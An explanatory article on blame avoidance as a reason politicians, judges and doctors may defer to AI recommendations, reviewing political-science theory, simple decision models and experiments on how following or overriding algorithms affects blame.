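# Blame avoidance as a political incentive to defer to AI recommendations

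## What is blame avoidance, and does it work for politicians?

Blame avoidance means acting to reduce the blame one expects or receives for a bad outcome, even if that means choosing a worse policy. Political scientists use the term mainly for elected politicians and senior officials, who can lose office, promotion or reputation when something they are responsible for goes wrong. A minister who hands an awkward decision to an independent commission may be avoiding blame, and so may a mayor who says after a flood that the state was responsible for the defences. Research on the subject dates from the 1980s and developed independently of AI. It is relevant to AI because governments can now use decision-support systems, which are software that analyses information and recommends options while a human keeps the formal decision. If the decision fails, a politician who followed the software can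 point to its recommendation. Political cover is the protection from blame that a decision-maker gets by pointing to someone else's advice or decision, and the prospect of it could lead a leader to accept a recommendation that should have been challenged.

Researchers have rarely measured blame avoidance in presidents or prime ministers. The studies below concern laboratory subjects, members of the public and local councillors, so it matters whose blame each study measured.

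### Weaver's argument

The starting point for research on blame avoidance is *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, in which the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. His argument begins with voters' negativity bias, which leads them to weigh losses and failures more heavily than equal gains and successes. Weaver (2013) distinguished two parts of this bias in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*. People are more sensitive to a loss than to a gain of the same size, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called loss aversion, and they also pay more attention to bad news than to good.

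Suppose a reform makes 1,000 voters better off and another 1,000 worse off by the same amount. If a loss is twice as likely as a gain to change a person's vote (a ratio chosen only for illustration), a politician who passes the reform loses two votes for every one gained. A politician who foresees this has a reason to leave the reform alone even when its benefits equal its harms, and perhaps when its benefits are somewhat larger.

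Politicians must stay in office to achieve their other goals, and Weaver writes that "those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed". His argument therefore holds even if politicians want more than office. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, extend it to other goals that scholars attribute to officeholders, such as institutional power, reputation and a political legacy. Blame threatens all of these, which suggests that even a leader who will never face another election has something to protect. Politicians try to avoid blame when they perceive it as a threat, so a government with a comfortable majority may carry out an unpopular policy without feeling threatened.

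Weaver derived from this several strategies that a politician interested only in good policy, or only in credit, would not choose. One is to limit the agenda so that a dangerous question never comes up. Economic integration with the European Union is such a question in Switzerland, and according to research cited by Hinterleitner and Sager, Swiss politicians increasingly reach international agreements behind closed doors and adapt national law only indirectly. Another strategy is to pass the buck by giving the decision to somebody else. The United States Congress did this with military bases when it let commissions draw up the list of closures. Congress could only accept or reject the whole list, so its members didn't have to choose among bases. A politician can also find a scapegoat, as when a head of government sacrifices a minister to win back popularity, or join the popular side, which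 Weaver called jumping on the bandwagon. Republican candidates come close to jumping on the bandwagon when they sign a pledge against new taxes because they fear losing a primary, whatever they think of such taxes.

These strategies change policy as well as reputations. Weaver stressed that politicians give up discretion, even where it would have let them claim credit. The standard example is indexing benefits to inflation. A legislature that raises benefits by a vote can take credit for each increase, but it must also answer for every year in which the increase is too small. If a formula sets the amount, nobody has to answer for it. Politicians sometimes take this discretion back, though. Weaver notes that Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts in the run-up to elections.

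### Before a failure and after it

Hinterleitner and Sager summarise Christopher Hood's three types of blame-avoidance strategy. Presentational strategies use excuses, justifications and framing to influence what the public thinks of an event. Agency strategies change who is responsible for it, by delegating a task, spreading it among many people or postponing it. Policy strategies change what the government does, with officials choosing rules and routines that leave little anyone could blame them for personally.

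Hinterleitner and Sager add an account of when each family of strategies is useful. They divide blame avoidance into an anticipatory form, used before anything has gone wrong in public, and a reactive form, used afterwards. In their two-stage model, an event becomes a public matter of blame with probability *p*. If it does, the officeholder suffers consequences such as resignation, demotion or a damaged reputation with probability *q*. The overall chance of suffering such consequences is therefore *p* × *q*. Anticipatory moves can lower *p* by keeping the matter quiet and *q* by preparing a defence, while reactive moves can only affect *q*.

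Taking advice for protection is an anticipatory form of blame avoidance, and the model shows how it could reduce a minister's risk. If a failed policy has a one-in-five chance of becoming a scandal, and the minister has a one-in-two chance of losing the job in a scandal, the minister's risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. An expert report does little to change the first number, because the failure is just as visible, unless the experts also improve the policy. If the report lowers the second number to one in four, the risk falls to 5 per cent. But the minister must have the report before the policy fails. Hinterleitner and Sager observe that agency strategies are hard to set up once the media are covering a failure, and that they lack credibility if an official puts them together in a hurry. By then, the minister is left mostly with presentational strategies.

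Their most useful example is parole. Officials who decide whether to release a potentially dangerous prisoner early often rely on expert commissions to back up the decision. The officials remain politically responsible, but they can point to the commission's support if the prisoner reoffends.

A politician who makes a decision less visible, or passes it to others, cannot easily take credit when it turns out well, and no politician can delegate everything. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect more blame-avoiding arrangements in policy areas that are politically charged and prone to crisis, where the fear of blame outweighs the hope of credit. Military decisions seem to qualify, though this extrapolates from their argument and they do not test it.

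In nearly every real case, an arrangement that reduces blame may have been created for another reason. Governments set up expert bodies because they want expertise, and a politician may benefit from a confusing set of agencies that nobody designed to deflect blame. Successful efforts to avoid blame in advance are also hard to observe, because the scandal they were meant to prevent doesn't occur. So the fact that a commission protected a minister is weak evidence that the minister wanted protection, and researchers have to establish the motive separately.

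### Delegation, advice and deference

Most of the experiments concern delegation, while the argument about AI depends largely on advice and deference. Delegation is handing the decision itself to another person or system. Advice is a recommendation that leaves the decision with the person who receives it. Deference is following a recommendation without testing it against one's own judgment or other evidence.

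A parole official who agrees to be bound by the commission's vote has delegated the decision. An official who reads the commission's report, reviews the prisoner's file and then agrees has taken advice. An official who signs whatever the commission sends has deferred. Deference is the awkward case because the commission in practice makes a decision that is formally the official's. It can come from trust or overwork and need not involve blame.

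Results on delegation probably overstate how well taking advice protects someone from blame, whether the advice comes from a general or an algorithm. Someone who delegates a decision can say that the choice was not theirs, but someone who takes advice could have refused it, so an observer may hold them just as responsible as if they had received none.

### What the experiments found

Delegation does shift blame in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let subjects choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or delegate the choice to someone else. Participants could then punish one another, which showed whom they held responsible for the outcome. Delegating effectively shifted responsibility, and the wish to shift it could be a strong motive for delegating. The second finding matters more for a theory of incentives because it concerns why people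 delegate, which a controlled game can separate from the effects of delegating more easily than studies of real commissions can. Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a simple measure of responsibility, which outperformed measures based on inequity. This fits the idea that people punish according to who caused a bad result, and not only how unfair it was. However, the subjects were playing for money in a laboratory, and had no public record or opposition party to worry about.

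Survey experiments are closer to politics, but their results are less consistent. Oliver James and colleagues tested in England whether citizens blame politicians less for a failed public service when someone else runs it, and did not find the expected reduction when a private contractor did. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants across a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out to the private sector did reduce blame on politicians. The shifts in blame were typically weaker in the two East Asian samples, as the researchers had predicted on cultural grounds. The later, larger study deserves some extra weight, but its disagreement with the English result is a reason to treat the effect as real but not something politicians could count on everywhere.

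American commissions suggest that an adviser gives a politician little protection from blame when everyone assumes the politician controls it. According to Weaver, far more of these commissions fail than succeed. In 2001, President George W. Bush appointed a bipartisan commission on Social Security, the public pension programme, whose members had to endorse five of his principles in advance. Democrats attacked the commission as stacked and its findings as illegitimate. It presented several options instead of one recommendation, to avoid giving opponents a target before the 2002 elections.

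Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys (2024), in *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, examined whether politicians themselves try to shift responsibility. In November and December 2020, they surveyed 1,073 elected local politicians in Norway. Each politician read that school results in their own municipality were either better or worse than the average of comparable neighbours. About half also read that school performance matters to voters at elections. All the politicians then picked the most important explanations for the results from a list, choosing as many as they liked.

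Of the politicians, 86 per cent named school staff, 61 per cent parents, 44 per cent regional or national government, 37 per cent the local governing majority and 23 per cent the local opposition. They named staff even more often when the results were good, which suggests that they were not simply shifting blame to teachers. Governing politicians did not shift blame to their local opponents either. When results were poor, they were more likely than politicians outside the majority to name the local government, which their own side ran.

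Results affected only the blame placed on higher levels of government, and the effect depended on party. Among politicians whose party was outside the national government, bad results raised the odds of naming higher levels of government by about 36 per cent compared with good results. Among those whose party was in the national government, bad results lowered the odds by about a third. (Both figures are calculated from the published regression coefficients.) Schönhage and colleagues argue against reading this as sincere partisan belief, because a bias in perception should appear just as strongly against rivals on the same council, and it did not. However, school staff ranked first whether or not politicians were reminded about elections, which fits a little awkwardly with a theory based on fear of voters. Norwegian local politics also relies on compromise, so the absence of blame-shifting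 between local politicians may not carry over to more combative systems. The survey also measured whom politicians hold responsible, not whether voters would accept the excuse.

Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, found that elected executives who accepted blame for a crisis kept more support among American respondents than those who deflected it, though avoiding the crisis altogether was better still. They used a nationally representative panel and online samples, and presented both real and invented crises. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the executive had accepted responsibility, that the executive had blamed others, or neither. Miller and Reeves measured approval, willingness to vote for the executive and views of the executive's leadership. Deflecting blame either didn't help executives or made matters worse, and the pattern held after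 accounting for partisanship and the severity of the crisis. Accepting blame helped largely because people thought better of the leadership of executives who took responsibility.

This seems at first to contradict the work on delegation. If citizens blame a politician less when a contractor runs the service, why doesn't it help the politician to point out that a contractor runs it?

The results differ partly because the replication measured blame for a failure, while Miller and Reeves measured support for a politician. A voter can accept that the contractor ruined the roads and still think the mayor is a worse leader for saying so on television.

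Whether blame avoidance works probably also depends on when the excuse arises and who offers it. In the delegation experiments, the division of labour is part of the situation before anything fails, and the politician does not have to offer it as an excuse. In Miller and Reeves's experiments, the executive offers the excuse after the event, when everyone can see the motive for it. This fits the distinction between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance, and the observation that responsibility shifted in haste is not credible.

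If that reading is right, political cover should work best when the politician does not have to invoke it. A journalist or a committee of inquiry finds the advice on file, while the leader accepts responsibility in general terms and gets credit for doing so. None of these experiments tested an executive who had a prior arrangement to share responsibility but claimed the blame anyway, so the size of the advantage is unknown. But a leader who expected it would have reason to collect recommendations before a risky decision and say very little about them afterwards.

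## How could an AI recommendation protect a leader from blame?

An AI recommendation could give a leader political cover because it exists before the decision and usually stays on file. The clearest account of this protection concerns judges. In parts of the United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant see a software-generated score for how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score, after which the defendant commits a crime. Critics could then point to a precise-looking number that the judge saw and set aside. Surden concluded that "the safer route for the judge is to simply adopt the automated recommendation" and to cite the score if anyone objects.

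Surden considered this an ethical problem because the score looks more exact than it is, and because accountability shifts from the judge to the system, and from the public sector to a private firm if a company owns the system. The apparent precision may also help software protect a leader from blame better than a human adviser could. A politician would find it harder to explain away a recorded risk of 82 per cent later than a colleague's unease. Software may also look more neutral than a commission whose members the president chose, although someone in government still chose the supplier.

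### Two claims in one argument

Surden's argument contains two claims. The first is that following a recommendation lowers the blame a decision-maker receives when the decision fails. The second is that a decision-maker who overrides a recommendation receives extra blame if the decision fails. Both claims use a judge without software as the baseline. If the public would give that judge 10 points of blame for a release that ends in a crime, a judge who released on the software's advice would get fewer than 10, and one who released against its advice would get more.

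The example of the high score mainly supports the second claim. A judge who follows a high score keeps the defendant in jail, so there is no new crime to answer for, and nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved well. The first claim matters more when the software recommends release. Albright (2025) models this case in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. In the model, a judge who followed the recommendation is penalized less for a visible mistake, because some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 were consistent with that model.

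If either claim is true, decision-makers have an incentive to defer. They can expect less blame for a failure after following the AI's recommendation than after overriding it, whether because following reduces blame or because overriding increases it.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how large the incentive could be. An AI system recommends an option that fails with probability *q* (unrelated to the *q* in Hinterleitner and Sager's model), and the leader has an alternative that fails with probability *r*. If the chosen option fails, the leader receives *F* points of blame if they followed the AI and *O* points if they overrode it. If it succeeds, they receive none. The leader knows both probabilities and wants only to minimise expected blame. The two failures would be equally bad for everyone else.

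Following then costs *q* × *F* in expected blame, and overriding costs *r* × *O*. The leader overrides only if

*r* < *q* × *F*/*O*.

If a failure brings the leader as much blame after following the AI (*F*) as after overriding it (*O*), the leader picks the option less likely to fail. Suppose instead that *F* is 6, *O* is 10, and the AI's option fails 40 per cent of the time (*q* = 0.40). The leader then overrides the AI only if the alternative's chance of failure is below 0.40 × 6/10, or 0.24. The leader therefore rejects alternatives that fail between 24 and 40 per cent of the time, although they are safer than the AI's option. An alternative that fails 30 per cent of the time carries 3.0 points of expected blame, while following the AI carries 2.4. Across a hundred such decisions, following the AI would produce about ten more failures than choosing the alternative.

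In the table, *q* stays at 0.40 and a failure without any AI advice brings 10 points of blame. The last two columns show expected blame when the alternative fails 30 per cent of the time.

| Which claim is true | *F* | *O* | Leader overrides if *r* is below | Following costs | Overriding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Following lowers blame | 6 | 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
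| Overriding raises blame | 10 | 16.7 | 0.24 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 6 | 16.7 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

The second and third rows have the same threshold, so an observer who saw only the final decisions couldn't tell which claim was true. But the two claims predict different behaviour before the advice arrives. Without an AI, a leader who already knew of both options would choose the safer one, at an expected cost of 3.0. If following the AI lowers blame, its recommendation reduces that cost to 2.4, so the leader has a reason to ask for it. If overriding the AI raises blame and following it gives no protection, a recommendation raises the cost to at least 4.0, so the leader would prefer not to have one unless the software might reveal something new.

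Few leaders care only about blame. Suppose the leader also minds the failure itself, whoever is blamed, and gives that another 10 points. With the original values of *F* and *O*, a failure now counts for 16 points if the leader followed the AI and 20 if the leader overrode it, so the threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.32. The incentive to defer is weaker, but the leader still rejects alternatives that fail between 32 and 40 per cent of the time.

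### Why question the recommendation at all?

The same arithmetic applies when the leader has no alternative yet and must decide whether to look for one. The leader could order an inquiry, in which staff check the AI's data or ask a second team for a plan. Suppose the inquiry has a 50 per cent chance of finding an alternative that fails 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise finds nothing.

If *F* and *O* are both 10, a leader who asks no questions expects 4.0 points of blame. With an inquiry, the leader has an even chance of expecting 3.0 or 4.0 points, which averages 3.5. The inquiry is worth half a point, and the leader should order it if the time and trouble it takes are a smaller burden than that. If *F* is 6, the leader expects 2.4 points without an inquiry. Finding the alternative wouldn't change the leader's decision, because overriding the AI would raise the expected blame to 3.0.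 The inquiry is therefore worth nothing to the leader, although acting on its findings would have cut the average chance of failure from 40 to 35 per cent.

A leader whom an AI recommendation protects from some blame can still have reason to look into it. If the inquiry might find an alternative that fails only 10 per cent of the time, it reduces the leader's expected blame by 1.5 points when *F* is 10 and by 0.7 when *F* is 6. The leader should therefore investigate a recommendation that might be badly wrong, but lose interest in one that is probably only a little worse than the best available.

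An inquiry also creates a record, and a recorded doubt may raise *F*. If a memo warns that the AI's data are out of date and the leader still follows the AI, critics can say the leader knew. Suppose the memo raises *F* from 6 to 8, and the staff will write it whether or not they find an alternative. If they find one, the leader's expected blame is 3.0 for overriding the AI and 3.2 for following it, so the leader overrides. If they find nothing, the leader follows the AI, with expected blame of 3.2. The average is 3.1, compared with 2.4 if the leader asks no questions. A written memo gives the leader a reason to choose the safer option, but a leader who foresees this will not want anyone to write it.

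That result depends on how observers interpret the record. They might see an inquiry as a sign of care, which would lower *F* and give the leader a reason to order one. Evidence is needed to determine which reaction is more common and whether cover reduces scrutiny in practice.

### When the recommendation becomes the default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) developed a fuller model of the second claim in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a decision-maker, such as a bail judge, chooses between a safe action (jail) and a risky one (release). The judge incurs a loss of *c*₁ for jailing someone who would have behaved, and a loss of *c*₂ for releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear. The judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a large database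 of past cases.

A judge with no fear of overriding the algorithm releases a defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). McLaughlin and Spiess add a further loss, Δ, which the judge suffers only after going against the recommendation and turning out to be wrong. When the algorithm recommends jail, this loss lowers the threshold for release to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ). With invented costs of 1 for *c*₁, 3 for *c*₂ and 4 for Δ, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to 12.5 per cent. The judge then jails defendants whose risk lies between those figures, despite having considered the algorithm's information and concluded that release is the better decision.

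As the extra loss Δ grows, the judge follows the recommendation more often. At the extreme, the judge departs from it only when sure of being right. Decisions get worse because the judge's private information no longer affects them. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can even be worse than none when Δ is very large and the algorithm has much less information than the judge. A head of government could be in that position. The leader may have heard something from a foreign counterpart that is not in any military system's data, and a leader anxious about blame would fail to act on it.

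The extra loss from overriding a recommendation may depend on whether the recommendation was to act or not to act. A doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit, while one who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer. The difference is less clear in military decisions. A leader who ignores an AI warning and then suffers an attack has made a visible mistake, while one who strikes first on a false warning may be able to claim that the strike prevented an attack. That would make warnings especially hard to override. But a strike that kills civilians is also a visible mistake, so a recommendation against striking could be just as hard to override.

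McLaughlin and Spiess give two possible sources of the extra loss from a mistake made against advice. One is institutional, since a bad outcome after ignoring advice can lead to an audit or a lawsuit. The other is the decision-maker's own loss aversion. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses λ times as strongly as gains, the extra loss equals (λ − 1) times the ordinary loss from the mistake. If λ is 2, a mistake made against advice feels twice as bad as the same mistake made following it. A leader could therefore defer without thinking about how others will judge the decision, so deference alone doesn't prove blame avoidance.

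They also consider a penalty for every departure from the recommendation, even a successful one, which a leader might face if their generals resent being overruled. This penalty is a stronger deterrent, because a decision-maker may then follow advice they are certain is wrong. In the illustration above, a fixed penalty of 3 points for any override would exceed the 2.4 points lost by following the recommendation, so the leader would refuse even an alternative that was certain to succeed.

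They propose that the designer have the software give the distorting recommendation less often, or give no recommendation when it is least certain. If withholding a recommendation carries no extra loss, there is always a policy of this kind that does at least as well as the human alone or the software alone, whichever is better.

However, McLaughlin and Spiess note that pressure to follow a recommendation can improve decisions when the decision-maker's priorities already differ from the designer's. In the simpler model, it can also help when the leader is overconfident. For example, a leader might believe an alternative fails 30 per cent of the time when it actually fails 50 per cent of the time. Deferring to a recommended option that fails 40 per cent of the time would then do less damage.

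### Overriding as a sign of skill

People who care about their reputations may also have a reason to override an algorithm's recommendation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who predicts one of two outcomes with an algorithm's help. A manager judges the worker's ability from the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and the outcome. Half of workers predict better than the algorithm, and the other half predict worse. Each worker knows which type they are, but the manager does not.

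The firm does best when skilled workers use their own judgment and unskilled workers follow the algorithm, but Weitzner shows that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would prove that a worker was skilled, so everyone would want to do it. In equilibrium, unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it, even though they know it is more accurate than they are. In one of Weitzner's examples, the algorithm is right 60 per cent of the time, but workers who can see its prediction are right only 58.5 per cent of the time.

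In this setting, a failed override damages a worker's reputation less than a failure after following the algorithm, so *O* is smaller than *F* in the earlier illustration. Suppose unskilled workers are right 55 per cent of the time, the algorithm 70 per cent and skilled workers 90 per cent. Weitzner's equations then imply that a manager who sees a worker make a mistake by following the algorithm would put the chance that the worker is skilled at about 13 per cent. After a mistaken override, the chance is about 26 per cent, because skilled workers override more often.

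Weitzner cites research in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who relied on computerised recommendations. This fits the idea that following advice looks weak. Miller and Reeves's finding that voters reward leaders who accept responsibility suggests something similar, though it concerns what an executive says after a crisis.

Adding credit for successful overrides to the illustration shows how the two incentives compete. If a successful override earns the leader *S* points more than success after following the AI, and *q* stays at 0.40, *F* at 6 and *O* at 10, the leader overrides when *r* is below (*q* × *F* + *S*)/(*O* + *S*). With *S* at 1, the threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.31, and the leader accepts the alternative that fails 30 per cent of the time. Once *S* passes about 2.7, the threshold exceeds 0.40, and the leader overrides the AI even for some options that are more likely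 to fail than its recommendation. Weaver's argument that voters notice failures more than successes suggests that *S* is small for politicians, but even a small *S* raises the threshold in this model.

Weitzner's conditions fit national leaders only in part. The model works best for consequential, infrequent decisions, such as those about war, because an evaluator who sees hundreds of predictions soon learns who is skilled. But in the model the evaluator also learns which prediction was right, and that is harder to learn about a war than about a cash-flow forecast. A leader who rejects a recommended strike usually can't show that it would have failed. The incentive to override the algorithm also disappears if the evaluator can't see its output or if the worker's pay doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion.

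### What the leader has to believe

In the illustrative model, the leader doesn't have to trust the AI, and follows it despite thinking the alternative is safer. This distinguishes blame avoidance from automation bias, in which people over-rely on a machine because they believe it or fail to check it. The leader must believe that a failure would bring less blame after following the AI than after overriding it, which means expecting the recommendation to become public and critics to respect it. Even if this belief is mistaken, it could still lead the leader to defer, accepting a worse policy without gaining any protection.

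McLaughlin and Spiess's model requires only that the leader expects to suffer more from a mistake if it went against advice. If that suffering is private regret, the model applies even if the recommendation never becomes public. In Weitzner's model, the leader must believe that observers will see both the advice and the decision, and that these observers think some leaders have better judgment than the AI. The leader must also have a view of their own ability, since this determines whether an override is honest confidence or a bluff.

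Secrecy probably strengthens a leader's fear of blame relative to the wish to look skilled. Military advice is usually classified when a leader acts on it, and inquiries tend to follow disasters, so the public is more likely to learn of an override that failed than of one that worked, although a leader can leak a success. If observers come to believe that the AI outperforms every leader, overriding it will no longer suggest skill, but a failed override could still attract extra blame.

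## Are officials blamed less for following an algorithm, or more for overriding one?

Experimental evidence is stronger that overriding an algorithm increases blame than that following one reduces it, but the most direct test with a public official found little sign of either effect. Testing the two claims separately requires one group of observers to judge a bad decision that followed an AI's advice, a second to judge the same decision made against the advice, and a third to judge it made without AI. Most studies lack at least one of these groups. The experiments have covered a judge, doctors, government agencies and players in games for money, so the results apply to heads of government only by analogy.

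### A judge who released a drunk driver

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested both claims with a story much like the one Surden imagined. They wrote it with a law-enforcement professional who had spent more than 20 years evaluating defendants for judges. In the story, a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The offender then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian.

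In one version the judge decides alone, and in the other six the judge has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice is either for probation, which the judge follows, or for prison, which the judge overrides. Each respondent read only one version, then rated from 1 to 10 how much they blamed everyone involved. Before analysing the answers, the researchers registered a prediction that both claims would hold.

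They presented the story to two samples chosen to match the American population, one of 923 people in June 2021 and another of 1,842. Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by 0.8 of a point, or about 9 per cent of the scale's length. They also blamed a judge who overrode it more than one who decided alone, by half a point, or about 6 per cent. The researchers could not distinguish between the two increases, and a probation officer's advice had much the same effect as an algorithm's. Respondents who identified strongly as Republicans blamed the judge more in both cases.

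In March 2022, a new sample of 1,423 Americans read only the three most important versions, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. This time, blame did not differ reliably between them. The earlier increases in blame had also been small, and they had not affected whether respondents would vote for the judge, which matters because many American states elect judges. The safest reading is that the algorithm left blame for the judge roughly unchanged. In the terms of the earlier illustration, *F* and *O* were about equal, so fear of blame gave the judge no reason to defer.

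An average of roughly zero can conceal opposite reactions, and the 2022 survey, which also measured trust in seven kinds of experts, found some evidence of this. Respondents who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33 per cent more than those who trusted experts least did. They blamed a judge who followed it about 17 per cent less, though that pattern was weaker. Only people near the top of the trust scale, a minority, blamed an overriding judge more than a judge who had no advice. If the same holds for politicians, how much blame they risk by ignoring an AI depends on whose votes they need, and a leader whose supporters distrust experts might face no extra blame.

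Following the algorithm didn't help the judge, apparently because many respondents felt that the judge had handed over a decision the judge should have made. Those who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who said this blamed the judge more. Some explained in their comments that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the added blame for following the algorithm. They acknowledge that the estimate is not very robust, and the added blame in the 2022 sample was too small to distinguish from zero. Still, the explanation fits the distinction between advice and delegation, since respondents noticed when the judge did not seem to have made the decision.

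The experiment covers only mistaken releases, since a needless jailing would have left no visible failure. The wording of the story also had to differ slightly between the versions with advice and the version without, and the researchers warn that such details could affect the answers. All the data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Americans may have changed their minds about algorithms since.

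### Radiologists who missed what the AI had flagged

The evidence of extra blame for overriding an algorithm is stronger in medicine. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist fails to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient dies after treatment is delayed. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that the jurors were 1,334 American adults, who had to say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

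Jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had overridden the AI, but agreeing with it did not reliably protect the radiologist. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3 per cent found against the radiologist when no AI was mentioned and 50.0 per cent did when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure rose to 72.9 per cent when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. In the chest case, 78.7 per cent found against the radiologist who had disagreed with the AI, compared with about 64 or 65 per cent both when the AI had agreed and when there was no AI.

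One group of jurors learned that only 1 per cent of the AI's all-clear results were wrong. In that group, 34.0 per cent found against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI that there was no brain bleed, compared with 50.0 per cent of jurors who did not know the error rate. Perhaps the informed jurors reasoned that any bleed such a reliable system missed must have been hard to see. If so, an AI protects its user from blame only when the public knows that it is usually right.

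Another group of jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Bernstein says that jurors who know an AI makes mistakes are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it, and he suspects that the penalty for overriding comes from a belief that AI "gets everything perfect". A government that keeps its system's error rate secret would leave voters as uninformed as the jurors who weren't told the AI's error rate. Those jurors judged radiologists harshly for overriding the AI and gave them little credit for following it.

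The same researchers then tested whether radiologists could protect themselves by changing how they worked. As Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reported in March 2026, they gave 282 mock jurors the brain-bleed case, always with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. Half read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and half that the radiologist looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion each time. An earlier preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 per cent) found against the radiologist who looked once, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) against the one who looked twice.

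The lower figure is close to the 56.3 per cent in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who had no AI. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but an independent first reading seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for overriding. The story combined the early judgment with a second look, so the experiment can't show which of them influenced the jurors. AJMC (2026) notes that the researchers also don't know whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. In the earlier model, this is evidence that a record of checking lowers *O*, but it doesn't settle how such a record affects *F*.

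Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects radiologists to send patients for unnecessary tests as a result, as a theory of blame avoidance would predict. This is his view of the incentive, since neither experiment observed radiologists at work.

In an earlier American experiment, legal scholars at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either standard or unusual care. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who follow advice to use an unusual treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think. But the experiment can't separate protection for following the AI from extra blame for overriding it, because the doctor received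 AI advice in all four scenarios.

### When observers can take money away

Survey respondents give up nothing when they rate someone as highly to blame. In two experiments, observers could instead change what a decision-maker was paid, and in both, involving an AI gave the decision-maker some protection.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 60 people chose between a selfish option, which gave them 100 points and a climate charity nothing, and a generous one, which gave them 60 points and the charity 40. Most had first read advice, written by either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4, that urged them towards one of the options. Another 633 evaluators, from a representative American sample, could each spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a chooser, who lost three points for every one spent. The points were worth real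 money, though only a tenth of the evaluators had a decision carried out.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had been selfish without advice. They spent 4.33 points if an AI had recommended the selfish option, and 6.03 if the person had ignored an AI's recommendation to be generous. In this experiment, following the AI therefore reduced punishment by about 20 per cent, and overriding it increased punishment by about 11 per cent. The results were almost the same when the advice came from a human, at 4.35 and 6.21 points.

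The evaluators also seem to have disliked defiance itself. They spent about half a point more punishing people who were generous against advice than people who followed advice to be generous. The extra punishment resembles the fixed penalty for overriding that McLaughlin and Spiess considered, but was much smaller than the penalty for being selfish against advice.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, studied delegation with 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each player had up to five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For some players the agent was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that the researchers had set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. One answer, picked at random, decided whether a different player received extra pay. That player decided in advance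 how much to add to or take from the decision-maker's pay, up to 40 units (4 euros), if the decision-maker's own answer succeeded or failed, and if the agent's did.

In the algorithm group, players gave an average reward of 8.53 units when the decision-maker's own work had failed and 12.96 when the algorithm had failed. The protection was therefore an extra reward of about 44 cents, and on average decision-makers did not lose money after either kind of failure. In the other group, players gave 7.29 units when the decision-maker's own work had failed and 8.26 when a human agent's had, a difference that could be due to chance. Players rewarded successes about equally, whoever had done the work.

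Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine can shield people from punishment, while delegating to a person does not. The evidence that machines shield people is modest (*p* = 0.041, in a small sample). The evidence that machines and people differ in this way is weaker, because the study tested the punishment gaps for machine and human delegates separately and reported no direct test of the difference between them. Bartling and Fischbacher, by contrast, found that delegating to a person did shift punishment. A likely reason is that Bartling and Fischbacher's subjects delegated a choice to treat someone unfairly, while Feier's delegated a puzzle that anybody might get wrong.

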